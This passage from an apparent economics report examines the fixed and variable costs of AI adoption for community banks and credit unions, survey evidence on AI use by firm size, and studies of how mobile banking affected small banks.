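The guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. Banks still have to check these tools, and a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* says that banks' own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. A small bank therefore has to decide for itself how much checking a drafting assistant needs, which may take more thought than following a rule.

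Bank examiners have also begun to cover AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. The tiers could reduce the work for banks that use AI only for low-risk tasks, but every bank will need someone who can answer the questions.

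Official guidance can take time to absorb. In February 2026 the Treasury Department issued an AI glossary and a risk management framework for financial services (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*). The framework has 230 control objectives, according to the newsletter *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Roundup*. A compliance officer who spent two hours on each would need more than 11 working weeks. A small institution could reasonably skip many of them, but it would first have to work out which ones.

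The second task is checking the supplier. Before signing, a lender asks what the product does with customer data, which other companies handle the data, how the supplier tested the model and what would happen if the supplier failed. It then monitors the supplier and plans how it would end the contract. A credit union with ten employees has to ask nearly the same questions as a bank with 200,000. It can pay another firm to ask them, but regulators still hold it responsible, according to ABA Banking Journal's (2024) report on the regulators' guide for community banks.

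The cost of checking suppliers may fall. The bank regulators and the NCUA have proposed guidance meant to help institutions match their checks to the risk of each supplier. The guidance would not be binding, and the comment period runs until December 16, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). A proposed certification for suppliers, described by the law firm Clark Hill, would go further by letting many banks rely on one review.

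European law is stricter about credit scoring. The EU's AI Act treats AI used to judge whether individuals are creditworthy as high-risk, though it exempts fraud detection. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, document it, check the quality of its training data and confirm that it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. A lender that buys the system has fewer duties, mainly to supervise its use, keep its logs and assess its effects on people's rights. A lender that builds its own model takes on the developer's duties, which makes building relatively more expensive for small lenders, although the Act allows smaller companies simpler documentation. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. A deal reached in May postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to *AI Risk & Governance*, a page from RiskTemplate, which sells compliance templates.

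### Data

Storing data costs little for an institution of any size. A typical cloud price is two cents a gigabyte per month, so ten terabytes, more than enough for a small credit union's loan and account records, cost $2,400 a year. Larger customers may get a discount, but the saving is too small to affect competition between lenders.

Cleaning the data is far more expensive. Suppose a credit union wants a model to identify members who may soon miss payments. Its files may list one member twice, under a maiden name and a married name. A code that meant "refinanced" before a 2015 software change may mean "written off" in later records. Someone has to notice each problem, find out what happened and write a rule to correct it. Writing the rule takes about as long for 5,000 loans as for five million.

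Cleaning is therefore close to a fixed cost for each computer system. Large banks have more systems, often inherited from banks they bought, so they pay more in total but usually less per loan. AI should make some of this work cheaper, since a coding assistant can draft the correction rules and search for duplicates. But it cannot recover what the old code meant unless someone wrote it down, and in a small institution the only person who remembers may have retired.

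Many small banks also have trouble getting records out of the systems that hold them. Three quarters of the banks that CSBS surveyed in 2025 outsourced their core services entirely. About 16% named their core provider's limitations as the biggest obstacle to adopting new technology, and 62% expected the provider's responsiveness to be a challenge over the next five years, up from 13% a year earlier. That jump may reflect a change in how banks answered the question, since concern about the rate of spending rose from 1% to 59% in the same list. Even so, a bank that can get only a monthly file has little use for a model that needs today's balances.

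Privacy law can raise the cost of each record a firm holds. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of data from a large cloud provider to compare EU firms with similar US firms. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, the EU firms' data storage fell by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to the US firms.

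Demirer and colleagues then estimated what increase in the price of data would have produced the same response. In their model, firms combine data with computing power to produce useful information. When data becomes more expensive, a firm cuts back on data more than on computing, so the researchers could infer the equivalent price increase from the change in the mix. It averaged about 20%, but varied widely between firms and industries.

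A 20% surcharge on each unit of data would not in itself favor large firms, but it would if small firms faced a higher rate. Large firms would also gain an advantage if the law required one-off work, such as rewriting contracts and setting up a system for deletion requests. The method largely misses the cost of this work, because a firm that has already paid for it has no reason to store less data. The average therefore probably understates what the law cost small firms. US banks follow different privacy rules, so the 20% figure does not apply to them.

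### Staff

Large banks employ far more AI specialists than any community institution could. In his April 2024 letter to shareholders, JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon said the bank had more than 2,000 AI and machine-learning experts and data scientists. In May 2025, the bank told investors it planned to spend about $18 billion on technology that year.

JPMorgan Chase's technology budget looks less extraordinary relative to its size, at about 0.4% of assets. A $300 million credit union that spent the same share would have $1.2 million a year for all its technology. But if it employed as many AI specialists per dollar of assets as JPMorgan Chase, it would have about one seventh of a person, so it can hire one specialist or none. At $150,000 a year with benefits, one specialist would cost 0.05% of its assets, and if that person left, the credit union would lose its entire AI staff.

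Compliance hiring is also a bigger burden for smaller banks. In a simulation of new regulation, the Minneapolis Fed assumed that banks with less than $50 million in assets would have to add staff equal to 10% of their workforce, and that larger banks would add a smaller percentage.

Small banks report difficulty hiring, but more of them cite cybersecurity and cost as problems. In the 2025 CSBS survey, 41% expected attracting and keeping competent technology staff to be a challenge, while 66% expected cybersecurity to be one. When banks had to name the single biggest obstacle to new technology, 41% chose cost and at most 12% chose finding skilled staff. The share that considered staff retention an extremely or very important risk fell from 85% in 2022 to 68% in 2025, though those figures cover all employees, including tellers and loan officers.

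Specialists' pay is not falling the way model prices are, but small institutions may need fewer specialists than before. Training a credit model requires statistics and programming, while using a rented model to draft credit memos mostly requires someone who knows what a good memo looks like and has time to check it. Lloyd Hamm of River Run Bancorp in Massachusetts told CSBS that AI could do 80% to 90% of the work in annual reviews of commercial loans, leaving an analyst to check the results. Community banks already employ such analysts. It is harder to hire someone to connect the model to the bank's systems and take responsibility when it fails.

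### The price of models

The cost of using a model has fallen faster than any other cost of AI adoption. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents, far faster than the average rate.

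Model access is also the least fixed of the four costs, since a bank that processes a thousand times as many documents pays roughly a thousand times as much. Large customers can negotiate discounts, but these save little per loan because the model cost per loan is already very small.

Open-weight models help keep these prices down because any cloud company can offer them. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A lender that is uneasy about Chinese models would give up about three more months of progress, which matters little for summarizing tax returns. The developer of a closed model can charge extra only for tasks where the newest abilities make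 a difference.

A small institution that rents its own machines to run an open-weight model also faces a fixed cost. Eight AI chips at $3 an hour each cost about $210,000 a year if they run all the time, however many questions they answer. A large bank can keep them busy, but a small one would usually do better to pay another company per use, even though its data would pass through that company's computers.

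An institution's AI bill can rise even as prices fall. If the price per task falls 13-fold and the institution runs 20 times as many tasks, its spending rises by 54%. AI agents make this likely, since an agent that gathers documents, drafts a memo and checks its own work may process hundreds of times as much text as a chatbot answering one question. Epoch AI's estimate also applies to a fixed level of performance. A lender that always moves to the newest model because its rivals do gets better results, but its bill may never shrink.

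Once a model is cheap, further price cuts matter less. Suppose a commercial loan review takes ten hours of an analyst's time at $50 an hour, and AI does 85% of the work for $1. The cost of the review falls from $500 to $76, of which $75 is the analyst's time. If the model then becomes ten times cheaper, the review still costs $75.10.

### An illustrative AI budget for a $300 million credit union

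The budget below uses assumed amounts for a hypothetical credit union that gives all 50 employees an AI assistant and uses a supplier's AI to help assess loans. It shows the annual cost now and after a 90% fall in model prices that suppliers pass on in full.

| Item | Annual cost now | After model prices fall 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees and licenses | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Cleaning data and connecting to the core system | $40,000 | $40,000 |
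| Checking suppliers and contracts | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Testing and documenting the loan model | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Half the time of an AI coordinator | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| Ten hours of training for each employee | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $185,000 | $167,000 |

A 90% cut in model prices would reduce the total cost by less than 10%. The credit union would still spend 5.6 basis points of its assets on AI, more than the 5 basis points that AI saves in the threshold examples above. Even if the models were free, the project would cost more than it saved at that rate. A credit union that used AI only for drafting could drop most of the data and testing work and save up to $65,000, but it would give up any improvement in its lending.

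The credit union might be able to afford this budget. If its overhead is 3% of assets, it spends $9 million a year on overhead. The Kansas City Fed found that pay and benefits make up 54% of overhead at community banking organizations. At that share, the credit union would spend about $4.9 million on pay and benefits. AI would then break even if it saved the work of about two of the 50 employees and the credit union either reduced its payroll accordingly or gave those employees equally valuable work.

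A bank with $10 billion in assets, about 33 times as large as the credit union, would find it easier to break even. If its model fees were 33 times the credit union's and its other AI costs only 11 times, in line with how compliance costs grew with size in the 2014 survey, it would spend about 2.5 basis points of assets on AI, compared with the credit union's 6.2. The 90% price cut would save each institution 0.6 basis points, lowering the figures to 1.9 and 5.6 and leaving the gap at 3.7. Halving the credit union's data and coordinator costs would save it $52,500 a year, nearly three times what it would save from the price cut.

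## Who uses AI: surveys and usage records by size

Most surveys count a firm as an AI user whether it spends $185,000 a year on AI, as the credit union in the budget above would, or pays only for one employee's chatbot subscription. Surveys are still the main evidence on who has adopted AI, and the largest covers the whole US economy.

### The Census Bureau's survey

The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). It divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and questions each panel once every 12 weeks for a year (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) Data*). The sample covers nonfarm businesses of every size that have employees. About one business in ten replies, which produced some 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*,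 a Federal Reserve note).

Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". Since November 17, 2025 it has asked about use "in any of its business functions". A bank that used AI only to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in early 2026. Allen compared five large industries across the change and found that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. The sharp increase that appears when the two series are joined comes largely from the rewording.

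The bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026. To comply with an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. It also gives new examples, such as virtual agents for customer service, which may remind more respondents of something they use.

The table therefore stops at the last survey with the earlier wording, which covered the two weeks to October 4, 2026. The rates come from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). Willison used an AI model to average six consecutive surveys from the bureau's file, enough to include every panel once. The last column shows the approximate assets of a bank with that many employees, assuming one employee for every $7 million.

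| Employees | Firms using AI | Assets of a bank with that many employees |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% | Under $35 million |
| 5–9 | 21.1% | $35 million to $70 million |
| 10–19 | 22.1% | $70 million to $140 million |
| 20–49 | 23.8% | $140 million to $350 million |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | $350 million to $700 million |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | $700 million to $1.75 billion |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | Over $1.75 billion |

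In the table, AI use barely varies with size among businesses with fewer than 50 employees. Most of the roughly 3,500 credit unions with less than $500 million in assets would fall in that range, so if credit unions behave like other businesses, one with 15 employees should be almost as likely to use AI as one with 40.

AI use among the smallest firms may not reflect use among small cooperative and community institutions. Under the old question, the smallest firms consistently used AI more than slightly larger ones did, and they still do by a point or two. Allen notes that young firms are active AI users and also tend to be small. A two-person software company founded last year raises the average for its size class, while a two-person credit union is likely to be decades old and to run on a core processor's software.

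The top row, firms with 250 or more employees, also includes both a community bank with $2 billion in assets and a national bank with $4 trillion, so the table cannot show how their AI use differs.

### Why 18% of firms became 32% by employment

In the winter of 2025–26 the bureau added a longer set of AI questions, which about 117,000 businesses answered. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. When firms are weighted by number of employees, the figure is 32%.

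The difference arises because nearly all firms are small and most jobs are in large ones. By Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms and provide 27% of jobs, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and provide 56% of jobs. With these shares, the October rates average about 23% when weighted by firm and about 34% when weighted by job.

The 32% must also partly reflect higher AI use among the very largest firms than among other large ones. Around 30% of firms with 250 or more employees were using AI that winter, as were about 28% of firms with 100 to 249. Even if every firm with fewer than 250 employees had matched that 28%, the larger firms would have needed a rate of about 35%, weighted by jobs, to bring the total to 32%. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in finance, information and professional services.

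The 32% is the share of jobs at firms that use AI, which is much larger than the share of workers who use it for the firm's purposes. If a bank with 10,000 employees uses AI only in its marketing department, all 10,000 jobs count toward the 32%.

Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the bureau listed. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52% of AI-using firms, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and information technology at 41%.

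WeWork's *The New AI Divide* (2026), which analyzes the same data, reports that 64.3% of businesses using AI had made no operational changes or investments to support it. About 15% had trained existing staff, and only 1.3% had hired people with AI training. Most adopters had therefore avoided much of the fixed cost described in the last section. This shows that firms can start using AI cheaply, but it gives little indication of what a lender would spend to build AI into its credit decisions.

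The supplement also asked about employees' own use of AI, and 22.6% of firms said their workers had used it for work tasks. This is higher than the 18% for business functions partly because the question covered six months instead of two weeks, according to the wording in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Some workers also use AI without their firm having decided to adopt it. In a small bank, for example, a loan officer might paste an applicant's details into a chatbot that the bank hasn't checked.

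The most common reason businesses gave for not planning to use AI was that it did not apply to them (61.6%). Other reasons included limited understanding of what AI can do (22%) and privacy and security (20.7%). The share saying that AI did not apply was 63.3% among firms with one to four employees and 42.2% among those with 250 or more. These answers seem to count against the idea that fixed costs keep small firms out, although an owner who has concluded that AI would save too little to be worth the trouble could also describe it as not applicable.

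### Is the size gap widening?

The gap between large and small firms grew under the old question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) fitted trend lines to the first year of surveys, from September 2023 to August 2024. AI use rose fastest among firms with 250 or more employees, from 5.2% to 7.8%. Willison's chart shows every size class between 3% and 5% in late 2023 and between 7% and 13% by September 2025, so the gap between the highest and lowest roughly tripled.

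Under the broader question, the share of the largest firms using AI rose from around 30% at the start of 2026 to 40.7% in October. The rate for all businesses is a fair stand-in for small ones, since 95% of firms have fewer than 50 employees. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026) reports that rate as 17.3% in the survey for early November 2025 and 24.6% in the one ending October 4, 2026. The largest firms' lead over small ones grew from about 13 percentage points to about 16, but they were about 1.7 times as likely to use AI at both dates.

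The gap between large and small firms seems to have widened early in the year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that from December 2025 to May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Small firms then began to keep pace. The largest firms led the smallest by 18 points in the July release and by 17.4 in the October average, though the July figure is less reliable because it comes from a single survey.

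The gap in percentage points between large and small firms can widen for a while even if small firms are following large ones with a delay. Adoption of a technology usually starts slowly, speeds up and levels off as few non-users remain, so the gap would grow while adoption by large firms is speeding up and shrink after it slows. The largest firms had passed 23% before the broader question was introduced, so the smallest firms are at least eight months behind. The data cannot yet show whether adoption among small firms will level off at the same rate as among large ones.

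Adopting AI may be harder than businesses expect, especially for those with 100 to 249 employees. In January, 22.4% of businesses expected to be using AI by July, and 21.7% were. Among firms with 100 to 249 employees, 39.2% expected to be using it and 30.5% were, the largest shortfall of any size class. A bank of that size would have roughly $1 billion in assets. It is large enough to want AI connected to its own systems but may not employ anyone who can do the work. That would explain the shortfall, although the survey did not cover why plans slipped.

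### What companies pay for

Asking firms only whether they use AI exaggerates the lead of large firms. Suppose one in twenty departments uses AI, regardless of firm size. A firm with one department has a 5% chance of answering yes. A firm with ten departments has about a 40% chance, even though its employees use AI no more than those at the smaller firm. Usage records avoid this problem because they show how much each firm uses AI.

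In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) examined usage records for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that organizations buy and manage centrally. Three of the five researchers work at OpenAI, and the other two were paid contractors for the company. They matched customer accounts to the finances of US public companies and compared 417 companies that had an account with 11,784 without one.

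In 2024 the median AI adopter had 2,934 employees and $4.4 billion in assets, compared with 424 employees and $668 million for the median non-adopter. Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to adopt AI than the rest, and companies in the top 5% were 9.8 points more likely. The differences were slightly larger when companies were compared only with others in the same industry, so differences between industries do not explain them.

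These differences are large, given that only about 3% of the companies in the sample were adopters. The true adoption rate is higher because the researchers kept only a random selection of adopters to protect OpenAI's commercial information.

Among companies that had adopted, however, larger ones had fewer weekly users per employee, and they sent fewer messages and generated less text per employee. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be how companies roll out access. A company with 300 employees may give everyone access in its first month, while one with 100,000 may start with a few departments. Large companies may also have more employees with little use for a chatbot in their jobs, or may use other AI tools alongside it.

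Use per employee falls as company size rises, which is evidence against the idea that large companies use this kind of AI more deeply as well as more often. But the number of messages is a poor measure of value. Ten employees at a national bank who use ChatGPT to improve software that handles a million loans could save far more than 50 credit union employees who use it to polish emails.

Adoption was linked to past overhead spending as well as size. Chatterji and colleagues totaled each company's past overhead spending, giving older spending less weight, as a rough measure of its management systems and trained staff. Companies with a higher total per employee in 2021 were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise later. The link weakened and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded technology and research-heavy industries. If it holds for lenders, a well-organized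 community bank may be better placed to use AI than a disorganized bank several times its size.

The study covers only public companies, so it leaves out every credit union and most small private firms. Chatterji and colleagues warn that the effect of size could differ among these institutions. The study also measures use of only one product. It counts a company that rents AI from another developer as a non-adopter, and the researchers excluded companies they knew to be using OpenAI's other products, including ChatGPT Business. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore reflect which companies buy this particular plan.

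JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) covers many of the firms that the OpenAI study omits. Its researchers looked for payments to more than 500 AI services in the 2019 to 2025 records of 4.6 million small businesses with accounts at the bank. In 2025, 12% of the businesses paid for generative AI, up from 6.3% the year before and almost none in 2019. The records leave out free tools and AI inside other software, so they understate use. They also include only the bank's customers, many of which have no employees.

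Paid AI has become cheap to try. The median business that first bought it in 2019 or 2021 started at about $50 a month. For those that started in 2024, the median was about $20, enough for roughly one person's subscription. In 2025, 72.5% of paying businesses bought only one AI service. New businesses also adopt AI sooner. A tenth of the businesses that first appeared in the records in 2019 had paid for AI after 77 months. Those that first appeared in 2025 reached the same share in six months.

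These records support the argument that renting removes the barrier to entry, at least for light use. They do not show small businesses overtaking large ones, since the bank did not compare the two. A small shop can pay $20 and start the same afternoon, but a lender should first find out what the supplier does with customer data.

Other payment records give a much higher figure. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) put the share of businesses paying for AI at more than half in September 2026, over twice the Census rate. The data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate card company, whose customers are unlikely to be typical. A bakery that pays its suppliers by check has less reason to be a Ramp customer than a software company does.

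### Why surveys give such different answers

Surveys of executives and workers also show higher rates of AI use than the Census Bureau does. Allen compares three sources from late 2025. The bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, a survey of individuals, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. The 1,032 executive responses to the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty implied that 78% of the labor force worked at firms using AI of some kind.

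Much of the difference comes from the unit being counted. The Atlanta Fed's figure weights firms by employment, and a sample of workers includes many people from large firms. The questions also differ. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven technologies that included robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a firm with an automated warehouse could count as an AI user even if it had never used a chatbot. Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

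In the Atlanta Fed's survey, adoption of AI overall generally rose with firm size, but adoption of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, was similar in every size class except the largest. This roughly fits the rental argument, because language models are the kind of AI that small firms can most easily rent. However, the largest firms were still ahead, and the results come from one round of about a thousand responses, which leaves few firms in each size class.

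### Banks and other lenders

Financial firms use AI more than most businesses do. The Census Bureau's rate for finance and insurance was 33.9% in early May 2026, compared with 19.8% for all businesses, and WeWork gives 36.0% for July. But the sector includes insurance agencies and investment advisers, which far outnumber banks and credit unions, so the average may reflect AI use at three-employee insurance agencies more than at community banks.

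According to WeWork, a company that sells flexible office space, 62.7% of financial firms with 100 to 249 employees used AI in July, up 10.9 points since January. Among those with 250 or more, the rate fell 10.2 points to 42.2%. Taken literally, these figures mean that mid-sized financial firms overtook larger ones within six months.

Chance is a more likely explanation. Firms with 250 or more employees account for about 2% of responses, or some 440 of the 20,000 in a typical survey. If one in twenty of those is in finance, the July figure is based on about 22 firms and has a standard error of more than 10 points. A 10-point change could easily occur because different firms replied. Each release also covers only one of the six panels. The supplement's finding that 50% to 60% of very large financial firms use AI deserves more weight because it pools several surveys.

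Surveys of banks alone avoid the problem of insurance agents, but their results depend on who chooses to answer. In CSBS's 2026 survey of community banks, about 53% of respondents were piloting AI or using it in limited ways across specific functions. CSBS has no AI product to sell, but bankers who are interested in AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. If banks with such projects were twice as likely to respond as other banks, the share among all community banks would be about 36%.

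The CSBS figure and Wolf & Company's 100% can both be accurate, because Wolf & Company also counted ad hoc use and vendors' AI features. A banker whose card processor uses AI to detect fraud might truthfully tell CSBS that the bank has no AI project of its own. But Wolf & Company sells AI advice, so it gains if banks believe all their competitors are adopting AI.

The 53% of community banks that were still experimenting with AI or using it in a few places were well short of the changes to lending that would alter a bank's costs. The figure combines community banks of all sizes, so it cannot show whether banks with $100 million in assets lag behind those with $5 billion. That comparison would be more useful than the average for judging the effect of fixed costs.

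CSI's survey may overstate interest in AI because CSI sells banking software and is likely to reach institutions that already want to buy more of it. The priorities its respondents reported are also plans, and the Census forecasts show how much planned use can exceed actual use.

### Depth, quality and benefit

AI use can grow quickly even when the adoption rate stays the same. Total ChatGPT Enterprise output, measured in the units of text that the model produces, grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among companies that had already adopted by June 2025, it grew about fourfold, so Chatterji and colleagues attribute around half of the total growth to existing customers. A survey that records only whether a company uses AI would miss the growth among existing customers.

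Most people's use is still light. In the survey of individuals that Allen cites, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, and the executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

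The quality of an AI system is even harder to judge from these data. Suppose two banks both report using AI to detect fraud. One bank's model catches 80% of fraudulent payments and wrongly blocks one genuine payment in a thousand. The other bank's model catches 60% and blocks one genuine payment in a hundred. The two banks look identical in every survey described here, but the second loses more money and annoys ten times as many honest customers. To compare them, a researcher would need their fraud losses and error rates, which banks have little reason to publish.

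Adoption is an even weaker guide to benefit. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. Since 69% of firms were using AI, most users must have seen no such effect. Allen argues that a large firm is more likely to meet the threshold for answering yes to a question about AI, but that AI may matter less to its business than to that of a small firm that also answered yes.

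Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more business functions and tasks tended to perform better commercially. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether AI helped these firms or whether they were already doing well and had money and staff to spare for trying it.

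## How earlier digital technologies affected small banks

Firms may not have used AI long enough for its effects to show. But banks released their first phone apps more than 15 years ago, and businesses began renting computing power over the internet at about the same time, so economists can study how those technologies affected small institutions. Simply comparing early and late adopters would be misleading, because a bank that launches an app early may also have better managers. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which an outside event gives some banks or customers a technology sooner than others.

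### Small banks that were late with mobile apps

Haendler (2023), in *Essays in Banking and Consumer Finance*, looked up when each US bank first released an app for its customers. In 2010, only the biggest banks had one. By 2019, 80% of banks did, according to *How Mobile Tech Infrastructure Has Forever Changed Competition in Banking* (2025), an article from SMU Cox, the business school where Haendler teaches. Small community banks, which she defines as having less than $1 billion in assets, trailed larger banks throughout the decade.

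Cost was one likely reason. Haendler found informal estimates online that a banking app cost $500,000 to $1 million to build, not including updates or cleaning up the customer data behind it. For a bank with $300 million in assets, that is 0.17% to 0.33% of assets, or between a quarter and a half of a year's profit if the bank earned the median credit union's return. Some small banks may also have assumed that their customers would rather talk to a person.

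The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio frequencies to phone companies, released large new bands in the 2010s that came into use at different times in different counties. Extra frequencies let phones transfer data faster, which makes banking apps work better, so customers whose bank has no app miss out on more. Haendler used this as a natural experiment, comparing banks with and without apps in the same county as new frequencies became available. An extra 100 megahertz, about what many counties gained between 2015 and 2017, raised deposits by 7.7% at banks with an app, while banks without one lost deposits.

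She got similar results when she sorted banks by type instead. Small community banks lost deposits to regional and national banks. The small banks also paid less interest on deposits and charged higher fees, which brought in more from the customers who stayed but gave them a reason to leave. Community banks with more than $1 billion in assets, which do similar business on a larger scale, did not have similar losses.

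Losing deposits hurts a small bank's lending because deposits are a steady source of money to lend, and the activity in a shop's account shows the banker how the shop is doing. The same 100-megahertz expansion cut small-business lending by about 9% at the small community banks that survived. Haendler found that these banks' total small-business lending in a county fell by 15.2% when the lending that disappeared with closed branches was included. The banks that relied most on deposits cut small-business lending most, while mortgages, car loans and student loans from small community banks hardly changed. The chance that a county would have a net loss of these banks' branches in a year rose from about 15% to about 21%.

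The larger banks that attracted the deposits did not, on average, lend more to small businesses. Fintech lenders, technology companies that lend mainly online, filled part of the gap, but almost entirely in metropolitan areas. Small community banks made roughly a tenth of all small-business loans, so the 15.2% fall in their lending would reduce the national total by about 1.5% if no other lender stepped in. That loss is small nationally but could be serious in a rural county where no other lender knows the borrowers. Stein's theory predicts this pattern because customers can easily move deposits to a national bank by phone, while a small bank cannot transfer its loan officers' opinions of borrowers.

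Haendler's deposit estimates deserve more confidence than her lending estimates because they compare banks with and without apps directly. Her lending estimates use a bank's type as a stand-in for how digital it was, so anything else that hurts small banks when phones get faster, such as fintech lenders advertising on social media, would look like the effect of a missing app. Also, the licenses show how much radio spectrum phone companies could use in a county, but some companies may have taken years to build the equipment.

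### Which banks gained

*The Digital Banking Revolution* (Koont, 2023) studied the same decade and found that the winners were mid-sized banks, not the largest ones. Koont counts only 60% of banks as having an app in 2019, compared with Haendler's 80%, mostly because Koont excludes apps with fewer than five customer reviews. Of the remaining banks, 45% had such an app, and including them brings the total to 78%.

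Koont used the iPhone's rollout as a natural experiment. AT&T was at first the only US carrier that offered the phone, because Verizon, Apple's first choice, had turned down a partnership. Banks in areas with good AT&T coverage therefore had more customers with iPhones and more reason to build an app early. Koont compared banks whose markets had similar mobile coverage overall but different amounts from AT&T. A bank whose markets had full AT&T coverage was 57% more likely to have an app in a given year than one whose markets had none.

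After adopting a mobile banking app, banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets grew 3% to 4% faster than other banks. Larger and smaller adopters saw no such gain. Koont attributes this to the fact that larger banks tend to have better apps but lower customer ratings for their branches, so a mid-sized bank can offer both a good app and a branch where someone knows the customer. Apps also let banks lend far from their branches. Adopters made mortgages in 86% more counties without opening branches in new counties.

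To estimate the effect on the whole industry, Koont built a model of US banking and compared the actual market with a simulated one that had no digital platforms. The platforms reduced the national concentration of deposits, as measured by the HHI, by 6.9% and raised the number of banks serving an average county by 8.2%. Customers benefited, and total bank profits stayed about the same. But profits fell at banks with less than $10 billion in assets, even those with an app, and rose at larger banks.

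Competition as measured by the HHI can increase while small banks lose business, because the index squares each bank's market share and so gives tiny banks almost no weight. Suppose a giant bank with 15% of national deposits loses one percentage point to a bank with 2%, and several hundred tiny banks together lose another percentage point to the same bank. The mid-sized bank now has 4%, and the index falls by about 17 points. The tiny banks together lost as much business as the giant, but their loss barely affects the index, so a regulator watching only the index would see a healthier market.

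Koont's result is also evidence against Klein and Wieczorek's prediction that technology will squeeze mid-sized firms. Mobile banking helped mid-sized banks, perhaps because customers wanted personal service and convenience from the same bank.

Koont's weakest assumption is that AT&T's coverage, relative to Verizon's, was as good as random. Counties with more AT&T coverage were younger, poorer and more urban. The results held up when Koont adjusted for these differences, but others may remain. The coverage data also date from 2015, years after the iPhone appeared. The model leaves out banks with fewer than five branches, and by Haendler's count around 60% of small community banks have fewer than four. Koont's estimate of lost profit for "small" banks therefore describes the larger ones among them.

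Apps also changed which borrowers banks could judge well. In Koont's model, expected losses per dollar lent fell by 48% for high-income borrowers and more than doubled for low-income ones. A bank can easily assess a salaried employee's finances from an online form, but it may need to talk to someone with two part-time jobs and cash income. Small banks are supposed to be best at lending that depends on such conversations. Neither Koont's data nor Haendler's branch data cover credit unions, whose members may be slower to leave a lender they own.

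### Branches and the customers who depend on them

The small banks in Haendler's study charged their remaining customers more, and *Bank competition amid digital disruption* (Jiang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) found similar behavior with an earlier generation of mobile networks. The study compared places that got 3G service sooner with places that got it later. Phone companies prefer to build in growing areas, which banks also like, so the researchers used lightning, which affects the cost of expanding 3G (Higgins, 2023, slides discussing the paper). Any delay caused by storms should be unrelated to local demand for banking.

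Jiang and colleagues found that banks responded to digital technology differently depending on how much they relied on branches. Those that relied less on branches closed some of them and competed on price. Those that relied more on branches kept them open but raised their spreads, the difference between the interest they receive and the interest they pay. Keeping the branches made sense because many customers still needed them. Jiang and colleagues also found that mobile banking use rose by 40% among young consumers between 2013 and 2019, but by only 10% among old ones.

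For a bank with many older customers, this strategy can stay profitable for years. The customers pay for it, and the bank's market shrinks as they die. Some customers lose access to banking altogether. UCLA Anderson Review reported that among households with incomes below $30,000, the share that used banks little or not at all fell by nearly 45% for younger households and rose by more than 31% for older ones. Jiang and colleagues calculate that subsidies to help older savers use digital services could reduce these differences at a reasonable cost.

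The lightning method works only if lightning affects banks solely through phone networks, which is open to doubt. Florida, for example, has a lot of lightning and many retirees, who use branches more than other people do. Adjusting for age would deal with that example, but stormy places may differ from calm ones in other ways nobody has thought to measure. The study also sorts banks by how much they rely on branches, not by size. Many community banks rely heavily on branches, but so do some large regional banks.

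### Renting computers instead of buying them

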